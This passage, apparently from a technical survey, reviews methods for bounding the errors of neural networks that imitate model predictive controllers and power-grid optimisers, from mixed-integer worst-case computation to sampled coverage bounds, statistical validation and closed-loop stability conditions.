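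Their test case was a power converter with two states, current and voltage, and an input between 0 and 1. For a small network that imitated an ordinary MPC law, the worst-case error was 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the upper limit of 7 volts. They then designed an MPC law that tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. This network's worst-case error was 0.073, which is within the tolerance.

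Stability conditions sometimes also need the Lipschitz constant of the error. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) shows how to compute both the largest error and its Lipschitz constant exactly, in the 1-norm or the maximum norm. For any fixed setting of the binaries, both controllers are affine, so the error has a constant slope. In the example, the slopes are 0.1, −0.4 and 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 0.4.

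With several states and inputs, the slope becomes a matrix. To find the MPC law's matrix, the program shifts the state by one unit in each direction, keeps the same limits active and records how the input changes. A shifted state may lie where other limits would be active, so the program drops the sign conditions on the multipliers for that state. The network's matrix is the product of its weight matrices, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. A second mixed-integer program maximises the norm of the difference between the two matrices.

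Fabiani and Goulart tested six systems of masses joined by springs, with four to eight states and up to three inputs, each input limited to between −1 and 1. The networks had 41 to 73 neurons. The worst-case errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, and computing each took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop. Computing the Lipschitz constant, only near the target state, took between 0.8 seconds and 23 minutes. For the smallest system, listing all 2,235 regions of the exact control law took 122 seconds, while computing the worst-case error took 13. For four of the six systems, the listing did not finish within an hour. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) proves that some traditional controllers for linear systems with uncertain dynamics are also piecewise affine, and extends the error computation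 to them.

Run times depend mainly on the number of binary variables. Schwan and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons per layer. It also grew with the MPC horizon, because each inequality in the MPC problem needs its own binary variable. They note that the number of states does not matter in itself, although each limit on a state adds an inequality at every step of the horizon.

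A neuron whose input has the same sign at every permitted state needs no binary variable, so finding tight ranges for the neurons' inputs before solving the main problem can make that problem smaller. Sosnin and Tsay compared several methods for finding these ranges. Interval arithmetic is the fastest but ignores how the neurons' values depend on one another. CROWN captures some of this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the network's inputs. The most precise method solves two small mixed-integer programs per neuron to find its smallest and largest inputs.

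The experiment used 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 networks with one layer of 60 neurons, all trained to imitate an MPC law with four states, two inputs and a horizon of nine steps. Each worst-case error computation was limited to one hour and up to 32 processor threads.

| | Interval arithmetic | Mixed-integer ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers of 10: errors computed | 67 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
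| Six layers of 10: average solving time | 1,238 s | 885 s |
| One layer of 60: errors computed | 19 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| One layer of 60: average solving time | 2,173 s | 1,820 s |

The averages cover only the networks that every method solved. Finding the tighter neuron ranges took under six seconds on average, so it was worth doing, but the gain was modest. Sosnin and Tsay attribute the modest gain to the encoding of the MPC law, which tighter ranges do not improve. The law has more than 100 inequalities, each with a binary variable, while the network has 60 neurons. In a problem without the MPC law, bounding the states reachable in four steps, tighter ranges cut the average solving time for the deep networks from 996 seconds to 6, but finding them took almost 19 minutes.

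All these programs treat the network as a real-number function, so rounding of hidden outputs needs a separate bound or many more binary variables. Engineers can enter the pruned and rounded weights directly. One computation then covers both the training error and the error from compressing the weights, including any cancellation between them. Pruning also helps the solver, because zero weights narrow the neurons' ranges.

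### Networks that solve power-grid problems

Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem to find the generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading generators or lines. Its linear approximation, DC optimal power flow, is a linear program whose inputs are the loads. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the solution and computed three worst cases: the largest violation of a limit, the largest distance from the optimal decision and the largest excess cost. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, with 80% of the weights pruned to make the worst cases easier to compute. Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

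The largest violation does not depend on the optimum, so the program that finds it contains only the network and the limits. Solving it took 1.4 minutes on average, after 3.4 minutes spent finding ranges for the neurons. In a grid with 118 buses (nodes), the largest line overload among 100,000 samples was 15.6 megawatts, while the program found one of 510.8 megawatts.

Venzke and colleagues call their results provable guarantees, but they took shortcuts that weaken this claim. One was to remove the binary variable for every neuron that was always active or always inactive on the samples, 56.5% of the total. Such a neuron may still switch at a load outside the samples, and the program then excludes that load from its search. In the small example, a designer who had sampled only states up to 2 would have fixed the neuron as active and excluded every state above 2.25. The published figures therefore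 show that large errors exist, but there may be larger ones.

They also set the constants for the KKT conditions to 100,000 and checked afterwards that none of them restricted the solution, but a constant could still have excluded a worse load elsewhere. Very large constants also cause numerical errors. With a constant of 100,000, if a solver accepts 0.000001 as zero, a multiplier that should be zero can reach 0.1. Schwan and colleagues instead compute a valid constant for each problem by solving auxiliary programs.

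The loads that produced the worst cases lay at the edge of the permitted range. When Venzke and colleagues evaluated the networks only on loads between 68% and 92%, all worst cases for three test grids fell to less than a fifth of their former size. It therefore helps to train a network on a wider range of loads than it will be used on.

### Small errors with large costs, and the reverse

The next table gives the other two worst cases for the five grids that Venzke and colleagues could solve. The distance is a percentage of a generator's range, and the excess cost is a percentage of the generation cost at full load.

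| Buses | Distance from optimal decision | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| 39 | 64.4% | 3.1% |
| 57 | 18.6% | 1.8% |
| 118 | 265.7% | 1.6% |

The grid with by far the largest distance has the smallest excess cost. This can happen when several generators have similar prices. Suppose one generator charges $20.00 per megawatt-hour and another charges $20.10, and either could supply the whole demand of 100 megawatts. A network that picks the wrong one is off by 100% of the range but adds only 0.5% to the cost. (Distances above 100% are possible because nothing keeps these networks' outputs within the generators' limits.)

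In the one-neuron example, the state with the largest error is not the one with the largest excess cost. At $x = 2$ the error is 0.15 and the cost rises from 1 to 1.0225, an excess of 0.0225. At $x = 4$ the error is only 0.05, but the cost rises from 5 to 5.1025, an excess of 0.1025. For an error $e$ that keeps the input above its limit, the excess cost in this example is $\lambda e + e^2$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is zero at $x = 2$, which leaves only $e^2$, but it is 2 at $x = 4$, where the linear term makes up most of the excess. A designer who cares about cost therefore has to search directly for the state that maximises excess cost.

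A large worst-case error can also have little effect on closed-loop performance. One of Fabiani and Goulart's networks had a worst-case error of 0.283, more than a quarter of the largest permitted input. From 1,000 sampled starting states, its total cost was on average only about 0.001% higher than that of the MPC law. This average does not rule out a larger increase from some starting states.

The excess cost also gives a more direct bound on expected return. Suppose the objective counts all future discounted costs, and a single action by the network followed by optimal actions never costs more than $\eta$ extra. The exact formula for value loss averages this excess over the states visited, so the value loss is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. This bound does not need the Lipschitz constant of $Q^*$. An MPC objective meets the first condition only if its terminal cost equals the optimal cost of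 everything after the horizon.

### Excess cost without the optimality conditions

Venzke and colleagues used the KKT conditions for both the distance and the excess cost. On the 118-bus grid the two programs took 25.6 minutes on average, and for 162 and 300 buses they did not finish within three hours. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, showed that the excess cost does not need these conditions. Let $c(x, y)$ be the cost of decision $y$ for input $x$, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the network's decision, which must satisfy all constraints. Their program is

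$$\max_{x,\,y} \; c(x, \hat y(x)) - c(x, y) \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ satisfying the constraints for } x.$$

The maximisation problem does not constrain $y$ to be optimal, but $y$ is optimal at any maximum, because replacing a suboptimal $y$ with one that has a lower objective value would increase the difference. Schwan and colleagues had already used the same step in one of their stability conditions.

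The argument does not work for the distance between decisions. Maximising $|\hat y(x) - y|$ over all permitted $y$ finds the decision farthest from the network's, which is usually a bad one. Computing the worst-case output error $\varepsilon$ therefore still requires the KKT conditions. Computing the excess cost of an MPC law also requires them in part, because the cost of the network's action depends on the later inputs. Those inputs must be the best available after that action, but maximising would choose the worst.

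On the 300-bus grid, the new program has 325 binary variables on average, down from 861. Chen and colleagues let the total load vary by a given percentage and each individual load by a further 5%. With 2% variation in the total, the solve time fell from 1,303 seconds to 421, and with 5% it fell from 4.9 hours to 2.9. Neither program finished within six hours for 10% or 20% variation, or for any case with 1,354 buses.

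Unfinished runs can leave a wide gap between the upper bound and the largest excess cost found. For 1,354 buses and 20% variation, the upper bound after six hours was $236 million, about 400 times the largest excess cost found, $579,000. The search also missed the worst case on the 300-bus grid. The largest excess cost there at 5% variation is $651,164, and the maximum at 10% must be at least as large because the 10% range contains the 5% range. After six hours, however, the largest excess cost found at 10% was $596,984. A much faster gradient search took 49 seconds at 5% but found only $572,166.

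Since the program does not use KKT conditions, it also works for problems with yes-or-no decisions. Chen and colleagues tested it on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With 80 items, the program finished in 1.7 hours when the values and the limit could vary by 5%, but did not finish within six hours when they could vary by 10%.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that several studies found the worst-case performance of learned solvers to be often orders of magnitude worse than their average performance. Chen and colleagues mention a complementary approach, in which a network predicts a solution to the dual problem. This solution gives a lower bound on the cost of any decision, so it can certify an individual decision while the system is running, but it does not bound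 in advance how bad the decisions can get.

### Where exact computation fails

Each additional binary variable can double the solving time in the worst case. The exact computations against MPC laws described here used networks with at most about 100 hidden neurons, while an ACAS Xu network has 300. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes exact methods as typically limited to checking trained networks of moderate size with linear constraints. It instead uses faster, looser CROWN-type bounds during training, so that the network learns to keep its worst-case violations small.

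Non-convex problems are harder because the KKT conditions describe only stationary points, which include poor local solutions, as *Verification of Sequential Convex Programming for Parametric Non-convex Optimization* (2025) explains. Comparing the network with all of these points still gives an upper bound on its error if the true optimum satisfies the conditions, which requires some regularity of the constraints, but the bound may be far too large. For excess cost, the paper avoids this problem by leaving out the optimality conditions, much as Chen and colleagues do.

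If a problem has several optima, the distance to "the" optimal decision may not be a sensible measure. Suppose a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left with a steering command of −1 or on the right with +1, and the better side changes at some state. The optimal command jumps by 2 at that state. A ReLU network is continuous, so its worst-case error is at least 1, however well we train it. The network may also do badly on the control objective, because a command halfway between the two steers into the obstacle.

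All these programs also need a mathematical description of the optimal controller that a solver can use. A dynamic programming table can be encoded as a piecewise function, but each piece needs a binary variable, so a table with millions of entries would need millions of them. An optimal controller that exists only as simulation code or recorded decisions has no such description, so engineers have to estimate the largest gap from samples and an assumption about how the gap behaves between them.

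## Error bounds from sampled data

If two controllers' outputs can change only at a limited rate from one state to the next, the differences between them at sampled states bound the differences at all the states in between. Engineers only have to run the optimal controller at chosen states to use this bound.

### The coverage bound

Let $x$ be any permitted state and $x_i$ the nearest sample. The error at $x$ splits into three parts:

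$$\kappa(x) - N(x) = \big[\kappa(x) - \kappa(x_i)\big] + \big[\kappa(x_i) - N(x_i)\big] + \big[N(x_i) - N(x)\big].$$

The middle part is the error at the sample. The other two are the changes in each controller's output between $x_i$ and $x$. Suppose the optimal controller has Lipschitz constant $L_\kappa$ and the network $L_N$, no sample has an error above $\varepsilon_D$, and every state lies within a distance $\delta$ of a sample. Then

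$$\|\kappa(x) - N(x)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon_D + (L_\kappa + L_N)\,\delta.$$

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, used this bound to decide how densely to sample. For a permitted error $\varepsilon$, the radius $\delta$ may be at most $(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D)/(L_\kappa + L_N)$.

In the earlier one-neuron example, the optimal controller has a slope of at most 0.5 and the network a slope of at most 0.4. Samples at 0, 1, 3 and 4 all have an error of 0.05, and the state 2 is 1 away from the nearest sample. The bound is therefore 0.05 + (0.5 + 0.4) × 1 = 0.95, although the true worst-case error is 0.15. Sampling at every multiple of 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.195. The bound is loose because it allows the two controllers' outputs to change in opposite directions between samples, while a good imitator's output mostly changes in the same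 direction as the original's. The Lipschitz constant of the error is 0.4, less than half the sum of the two slope limits, 0.9.

### Six million samples for a reactor

In October 2026, Alsmeier and colleagues applied the bound to a simulated chemical reactor. Its state consists of four concentrations, and the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed to between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per litre. They designed an MPC law that tolerates input errors of up to 0.05, a tenth of this range, and planned for an error of at most 0.01 at the sampled states.

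The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and they fixed its Lipschitz constant at 3.5 before training. A product of the layers' spectral norms and the steepest slopes of the activations bounds this constant. Whenever a training step pushed the product above 3.5, they scaled all the weight matrices down by a common factor. For the MPC law they used 3.1531, the steepest slope they found at 10,000 states. The required radius was then

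$$\delta = \frac{0.05 - 0.01}{3.1531 + 3.5} = 0.0060.$$

In four dimensions, the centre of a grid cell is exactly one grid spacing from its corners, so a grid with a spacing of 0.0060 is dense enough. Covering the set of states where the MPC law operates took 6,417,883 samples. At the solver's average of 20.73 milliseconds per state, computing them takes about 37 hours on a single thread.

The trained network's largest error at any sample was 0.00138, much lower than planned. In closed loop, over 160 steps from each of 100 starting states, the largest of the 16,000 errors was 0.00086, which is 58 times smaller than the certified 0.05. If the assumptions hold, the true worst case lies between 0.00138 and 0.05. Better training would hardly narrow this range, because the distance term contributes 0.04 regardless of how well the network fits the samples. Certifying an error of 0.001 would require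 a radius 40 times smaller, and so about 2.6 million times as many samples, even if the network matched every sample perfectly.

The number of samples also rises steeply with the number of states. With the same constants and a range of 0.4 for each state, covering the whole box takes about 2,300 samples for two states, 20 million for four and 300 billion for six, which would take the solver about 200 years. The reactor needed fewer than the 20 million samples because the MPC law operates in just under a third of the box.

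Steep controllers require many samples even when they have few states. Alsmeier and colleagues also treated a drone that moves only vertically, with height and speed as its two states. The Lipschitz constants were 20 and 25, and a permitted thrust error of 3 newtons required 1.2 million samples. The bound was much tighter in this case. The error reached 1.92 newtons at one of the samples, so the certified value is at most 1.6 times the true worst case.

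Training the network to match the optimal controller's slope as well as its output can reduce the number of samples needed. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues tried this on a pendulum and obtained smaller errors at the samples. This tightens the bound only indirectly, through a smaller $\varepsilon_D$ or $L_N$. For the reactor, a network that imitates slopes of 3.15 needs an $L_N$ of about 3.15, so lowering $L_N$ from 3.5 would save at most about a fifth of the samples. A much larger saving would require a proven Lipschitz constant for the error.

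### What the reactor study leaves unproved

The network's constant follows from its weights, but the constant of the MPC law is an estimate. At each of 10,000 test states, Alsmeier and colleagues changed each state variable by 0.0001 in both directions, measured how much the optimal input changed, and took the steepest slope. This can only underestimate the true constant, because the law may be steeper between the test states, which number about ten per dimension in the four-dimensional state space. The estimate includes no safety margin, but the errors at the samples were smaller than planned, so the bound of 0.05 still holds if the true constant is at most 4.59, about 45% above the estimate.

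The second gap arises because the optimal input in nonlinear MPC can jump, as the steering command does near an obstacle. No Lipschitz constant holds across such a jump. The 2026 theorem therefore requires the nearby sample to lie in the same smooth region as the state, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this. The argument still works at kinks, because the law is continuous there.

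The training results rule out most large jumps in the optimal input. Between neighbouring samples, the network's output changes by at most 3.5 × 0.0060 = 0.021, and it is within 0.00138 of the optimal input at both. The optimal inputs at the two samples therefore differ by at most 0.024. A large jump between two regions that both contain samples would have caused a large training error. A jump could still occur around a pocket of states that contains no sample. Such a pocket must be narrower than the sampling radius in at least some directions, but the study does not rule one out, and inside it the error could exceed 0.05.

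0.05 is not a sound bound until someone proves a limit on the slope and excludes such pockets. For linear MPC with a quadratic cost, the control law is continuous and its Lipschitz constant can be computed, but it is often also possible to optimise the gap exactly, which gives a tighter bound. The coverage bound is most useful for nonlinear problems, but its assumptions are also hardest to check there.

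### Statistical validation

Samples can also support a weaker claim that needs no Lipschitz constant. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) begin with an MPC law that tolerates input errors up to some limit. They draw $p$ starting states independently from a chosen distribution and simulate the network in closed loop from each one. At every step they also solve the MPC problem and compare its input with the network's. A trajectory passes if the error stays within the limit until the system reaches a small region around the target, where a simple backup controller is known to work. They count whole trajectories because these are independent of each other, whereas successive states within a trajectory are not.

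Let $\mu$ be the probability that a randomly drawn start leads to a pass, and $\tilde\mu$ the share of the $p$ trajectories that passed. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge h\,\big] \le 2e^{-2ph^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\beta$ and solving for $h$ shows that, with confidence of at least $1-\beta$,

$$\mu \;\ge\; \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2p}}.$$

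The example was an unstable chemical reactor with two states and a permitted input error of 0.0051. Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed. With $\beta = 0.01$, the square root is 0.0087, so with 99% confidence, at least 99% of starting states lead to a pass. The whole procedure, including 1.6 million training samples, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

The 99% probability refers to the share of starting states from which the controller passes the test. The simulation has no randomness after the start, so a state that fails once fails every time, and up to 1% of states may fail. The 99% confidence accounts for the random choice of starting states in the validation. If engineers repeated the validation many times with new random states, the computed lower limit would exceed the true share of passing states in at most 1% of the repetitions. Neither figure applies if the device starts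 from a different distribution of states. A trajectory that fails the test may still be safe, since exceeding the permitted error does not always cause harm.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, but it requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare. If the true share of passes were below 99%, the chance of $p$ passes in a row would be below $0.99^p$, which is less than 1% for $p = 459$. The table compares the number of trajectories needed for 99% confidence when none of them fails.

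| Guaranteed share of passes | Hoeffding's inequality | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26,492 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2.6 million | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 265 million | 46,050 |

A direct calculation also works when some trajectories fail. With roughly 45 failures among the 34,980 trajectories, it guarantees a success rate of about 99.8% instead of 99%.

Hertneck and colleagues add trajectories and test again if the validation fails, and retrain the network if it keeps failing. Each test is another chance to pass by luck, so the stated confidence holds only for a single test planned in advance. Dividing $\beta$ by the number of tests corrects this with a modest increase in trajectories. For ten tests, the direct calculation requires 688 trajectories without a failure instead of 459. The conclusion in their example still holds because the direct calculation leaves a large margin.

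### Later versions of the statistical test

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, extended the method to a robot arm. Instead of limiting the input error itself, they set a less strict limit on how far that error moves the next state, and reserved part of the tolerance for model errors. They trained a network with 11 inputs and about five million parameters on about 50 million samples, but only about 90% of the sampled points met the criterion. If points failed independently, a ten-step trajectory would pass only 35% of the time, so they could not give a high-probability guarantee for whole trajectories. The arm had no failures in the reported experiments. The number of test trajectories needed does not grow with the number of inputs, but training an accurate enough network becomes much harder.

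For the impact wrench, Benazet and colleagues used the same inequality with a lower target of 97%. Their 35,000 trajectories gave a guaranteed share of 97.12% at 99% confidence. However, they did not design their MPC law to tolerate the permitted 2% error, so even a trajectory that passes is not proven to keep the hammer within its limits.

*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) tests safety directly by checking each simulated trajectory for stability and constraint violations, so it doesn't need to solve an optimal control problem for comparison. By default, it averages the two results with equal weight and treats the average as the probability that both requirements hold, which is too optimistic. For example, if every trajectory satisfies the constraints but only 98% are stable, the average is 99%, although only 98% of trajectories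 meet both requirements.

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, also validate networks statistically. A review, *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), describes a framework that validates a family of controllers with different settings, using a numerical measure of performance instead of a pass-or-fail result. This suits engineers, who usually train several networks and keep the best.

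In November 2026, Wang and colleagues used samples to bound the cost of a network's planned inputs. They divided the starting states of a two-tank water system into regions and, in each region, fitted a linear function that lies above the cost at 165 sampled states. The theory of scenario optimisation, which covers convex problems with randomly sampled constraints, guarantees with 99% confidence that this function falls below the cost on at most 5% of the region. They point out that this does not establish stability, because the closed loop may pass through the states where the bound fails. The 99% confidence applies to each region separately, so with 100 regions one might expect about one to exceed its 5% limit.

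### When each kind of bound is worth its cost

A deterministic bound covers every state in the set, however rarely the system visits it, and does not depend on guessing where the device will start. This matters if someone might deliberately steer the system towards a bad state, or if a single failure would be a disaster. A statistical test cannot practically confirm very small failure probabilities. To show that fewer than one start in a billion fails, engineers would need about 4.6 billion trajectories without a failure.

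For less extreme requirements, the statistical test needs far less data. It takes 459 clean trajectories whether the system has two states or twenty, while the coverage bound needs thousands of samples for two states and billions for twenty. The test also requires no smoothness assumption, and its error probability is explicit. The reactor study gives no such probability for its estimated Lipschitz constant, so its deterministic result may be less certain than it looks.

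Compression is another reason to prefer the statistical test. Engineers can run the device's own integer code in the simulation, so the result covers errors from training, pruning, rounding and overflow together. Rounding makes the output of a quantised network jump in small steps, so the network has no finite Lipschitz constant and the coverage bound does not apply to it directly. Engineers have to apply the bound to the full-precision network and add a separate bound on the compression error.

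The two approaches work well together. A coverage bound or an exact method can handle a small region where errors would be most dangerous, and a statistical test can cover the rest of the operating range.

### Surrogates that must never underestimate

Sometimes an error is dangerous in only one direction. A network that predicts the braking distance of a vehicle can safely overestimate it, but an underestimate can cause a crash. Any two-sided bound gives a crude way to prevent underestimates. If the network's output is always within 0.05 of the true value, adding 0.05 to it gives an estimate that is never too low and at most 0.1 too high.

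Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, two of them on secondment from Airbus, found a method that needs no Lipschitz constant. It requires that the true function $f$ never decrease when any of its inputs increases. They divide the input range into boxes and train a network $g$ that also never decreases, which they ensure by using non-negative weights and increasing activation functions. At the lowest corner $a$ of each box, the network's output must be at least the true value at the highest corner $b$. For every input $x$ in the box,

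$$g(x) \ge g(a) \ge f(b) \ge f(x).$$

Checking one inequality per box proves that the network never underestimates. If a car's braking distance in metres is a tenth of the square of its speed in m/s, the distance is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 44.1 metres at 21 m/s. With a box from 20 to 21 m/s, the network must predict at least 44.1 metres even at 20 m/s, which is 4.1 metres too many. Smaller boxes reduce this excess, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues therefore split boxes only where the function changes quickly.

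Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. In flight, the aircraft would compare the network's output with a threshold to decide whether it was safe to trigger an action. An ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 but underestimated the true value in about 35% of the test cases. The network guaranteed not to underestimate had an error of 309.3. Most of this error came from the coarse grid, whose 150,000 points amount to about seven per input. The true value rose by an average of 262.7 across a box. Training an ordinary network on values raised by 300 gave a similar error of 302.6 and no underestimates in the tests, but without proof that none could occur. They considered the guaranteed network's accuracy acceptable because overestimates only mean that the aircraft triggers the action less often than it could.

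The method suits quantities that a system compares with a threshold. It is less useful for a network that chooses the action with the highest value, because overestimating some values more than others can change the choice. It also cannot handle the many control laws that rise with a state variable in some regions and fall with it in others.

Where the method applies, it handles compression unusually well. Pruned weights become zero and rounded weights stay non-negative. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the compressed network's output still never decreases as its inputs increase, provided that the registers do not wrap around. Engineers then need only run the device's code at the lowest corner of each box and check the inequalities again. If some fail, raising the output by the largest shortfall restores the guarantee.

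## What an error bound implies for stability and constraints in closed loop

To follow a known output error ε through the closed loop, we can treat it as a disturbance. If the system moves according to $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$ and the network's output differs from the optimal input by $e_k$, then

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\kappa(x_k)+e_k) = f(x_k,\kappa(x_k)) + w_k, \qquad \|w_k\| \le L_u\,\varepsilon.$$

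Here $L_u$ is the Lipschitz constant of the system with respect to its input. The network therefore behaves like the optimal controller with an added disturbance to the state of at most $L_u\varepsilon$ at each step.

These pushes can add up. Suppose two copies of the system start in the same state and receive inputs that differ by at most ε at every step. After one step their states differ by at most $L_u\varepsilon$. Each later step multiplies the existing difference by at most $L_x$, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, and adds another $L_u\varepsilon$. After $n$ steps the difference is at most

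$$r_n = L_u\varepsilon\,(1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{n-1}) = \frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\,L_u\,\varepsilon.$$

This sum stays below $L_u\varepsilon/(1-L_x)$ if $L_x < 1$, grows in proportion to $n$ if $L_x = 1$, and grows exponentially if $L_x > 1$.

The system $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, with inputs between −1 and 1, is unstable because its state grows by 20% per step without control. If errors change each input in a sequence by up to 0.01, the state can differ from its error-free value by 0.26 after ten steps, 1.9 after twenty and 11.8 after thirty.

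### Tightening the constraints

Robust MPC allows for these differences by planning with the undisturbed model under tighter constraints, so that a plan within the tighter limits keeps the real system within the original ones. In the version that Alsmeier and colleagues use, the planned inputs stay at least ε away from their limits, and the planned state $n$ steps ahead stays at least $r_n$ away from the state limits. The plan must also end in a terminal set around the target, where a simple backup controller can take over. If a network stays within ε of the resulting control law, the closed loop is recursively feasible, meaning that from any state where the planning problem has a solution, the system moves only to states where the problem also has one. The closed loop is also input-to-state stable, meaning that the system settles in a neighbourhood of the target whose size shrinks to zero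 with the disturbance.

For the four-state reactor, where the permitted input error was 0.05, the constants are $L_x = 1.11$ and $L_u = 0.05$, and the design also allows for other disturbances of up to 0.001 per step. By the ninth step $r_n$ is 0.050. Each concentration may vary by only 0.4, so tightening the constraints by this amount at both ends removes a quarter of its range.

The supplement to the same paper contains a more extreme example, the drone that moves only vertically. Its height may vary by 60 metres and its speed by 50 metres per second, and the network's thrust may be wrong by 3 newtons. With $L_x = 1.05$, $L_u = 0.05$ and a horizon of 30 steps, the bound at step 29 is

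$$r_{29} = \frac{1.05^{29}-1}{0.05}\,(0.05 \times 3 + 0.001) \approx 9.41.$$

The tightening applies at both ends of each range, so it removes 18.8 metres (31%) from the height range and 18.8 metres per second (38%, though the supplement gives 37%) from the speed range. By step 46, no permitted speed would be left.

Most of this loss comes from the bound, not the drone. A thrust error of 3 newtons changes the speed of a one-kilogram drone by at most 0.15 metres per second in each 0.05-second step. After 29 steps, the speed can be off by up to 4.35 metres per second and the height by about 3 metres, if we ignore drag and the small extra disturbance. Tightening the constraints by these amounts would remove only 17% of the allowed speeds and 10% of the allowed heights. The geometric sum is larger because in it the whole difference grows by 5% per step, as if an error in height caused further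 errors in height.

The guarantee also requires that the backup controller can return the system to the terminal set in one step after an error has shifted the end of a plan. An error at the first step can move the planned final state by up to $L_x^{N-1}L_u\varepsilon$, where $N$ is the horizon. The drone example does not appear to meet this condition. Thrust changes the height only after a delay of one step, so no backup controller can return from far outside the terminal set in one step. With the published terminal set and Lipschitz constants, the condition permits a thrust error of at most about 0.4 newtons, not 3. The drone stayed within its limits in all 100 simulated flights, with errors of up to 1.35 newtons, but the theorem does not cover a network with errors that large.

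Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, state a similar condition in a form that is easy to check. Their network outputs the whole planned sequence of inputs, and they use the same geometric sum to bound how far the end of the plan can move. The planned final state must lie in a smaller copy of the terminal set. Suppose the backup controller multiplies the distance to the target by at most $q$ per step, measured so that the terminal set is a ball. A suitable smaller copy exists if

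$$r_N \le (1-q)\,R,$$

where $R$ is the shortest radius of the terminal set. In the example with growth of 20% per step, let $R = 1$ and let the backup controller halve the distance at each step. The input error may then be at most 0.0027 for a horizon of 20 steps and 0.0004 for 30. Extending the horizon by ten steps makes the requirement on the network more than six times stricter.

Yu and colleagues check the permitted error statistically along whole trajectories, much as Hertneck and colleagues did, so their stability guarantee is statistical too.

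### Unstable systems and feedback correction

The exponential growth of $r_n$ comes from comparing two systems that follow a fixed plan. A real controller measures the state at every step and corrects deviations. In the example, let the optimal controller be $\kappa(x) = -0.7x$ for states between −1 and 1. The closed loop is then

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - 0.7\,x_k + e_k = 0.5\,x_k + e_k.$$

With errors of up to 0.01, the state settles within 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02 of the target and stays there. The fixed-plan bound for the same error was 11.8 after thirty steps.

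Tube MPC builds this correction into the plan. It plans a path that assumes no disturbance and adds a linear feedback term that pulls the real state back towards that path. Deviations then stay in a fixed set, the tube, so the constraints need the same tightening at every step. In the example, the tube has a half-width of 0.02, and the feedback reserves 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 of the input range at each end. Schwan and colleagues used this method for their power converter to design an MPC law that tolerates errors of 0.1. Their network imitates the complete law, including the correction, so the device runs no separate feedback controller until the state enters the tube around the target. The device then switches to the linear feedback law, which takes the state to the target.

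Alsmeier and colleagues point out that adding a feedback term keeps the tube bounded only if the feedback makes deviations shrink. For a nonlinear system, it must do so throughout the operating range. A suitable feedback law may be hard to find.

On an unstable system, some goals cannot be met with any fixed positive error, even with feedback. At $x = 5$ in the example, the strongest permitted input, −1, only just holds the state in place. If the network outputs −0.99, the state moves to 5.01, and even the strongest input can no longer stop it from drifting away. A network with an error of 0.01 is guaranteed to hold only states up to 4.95. A smaller error enlarges this region, but no positive error extends it to 5, so the designer has to give up some of the states that the optimal controller could handle.

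The bound ε alone also cannot guarantee exact convergence. A network with an error of at most 0.01 may output zero whenever the state is within 0.014 of the target. The unstable system's distance from the target then grows by 20% per step until the network's output becomes nonzero, and the system never comes to rest. In a system that returns to the target by itself, outputting zero near the target would do no harm. To guarantee convergence, the error must shrink as the state approaches the target, or another controller must take over nearby.

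### Stability conditions for an existing controller

MPC laws are often not designed to tolerate errors. For linear systems with linear constraints, Fabiani and Goulart give two conditions under which a network can still replace such a law. Both conditions use quantities that mixed-integer programming can compute exactly.

The first condition concerns the worst-case error. The optimal cost $V(x)$ of the MPC problem measures how far the system is from its target. Under the optimal controller, it falls at each step to at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its previous value. An error in the input can raise it again, by at most the Lipschitz constant $L_V$ of the cost times the size of the push:

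$$V(x_{k+1}) \le \gamma\,V(x_k) + L_V L_u\,\varepsilon.$$

Let $c$ be the largest value for which every state with $V(x) \le c$ satisfies the constraints. If $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)c/(L_V L_u)$, the cost $V$ falls whenever it is close to $c$, so the system cannot leave the region $V(x) \le c$. It converges to a smaller region where the cost is at most $L_V L_u\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

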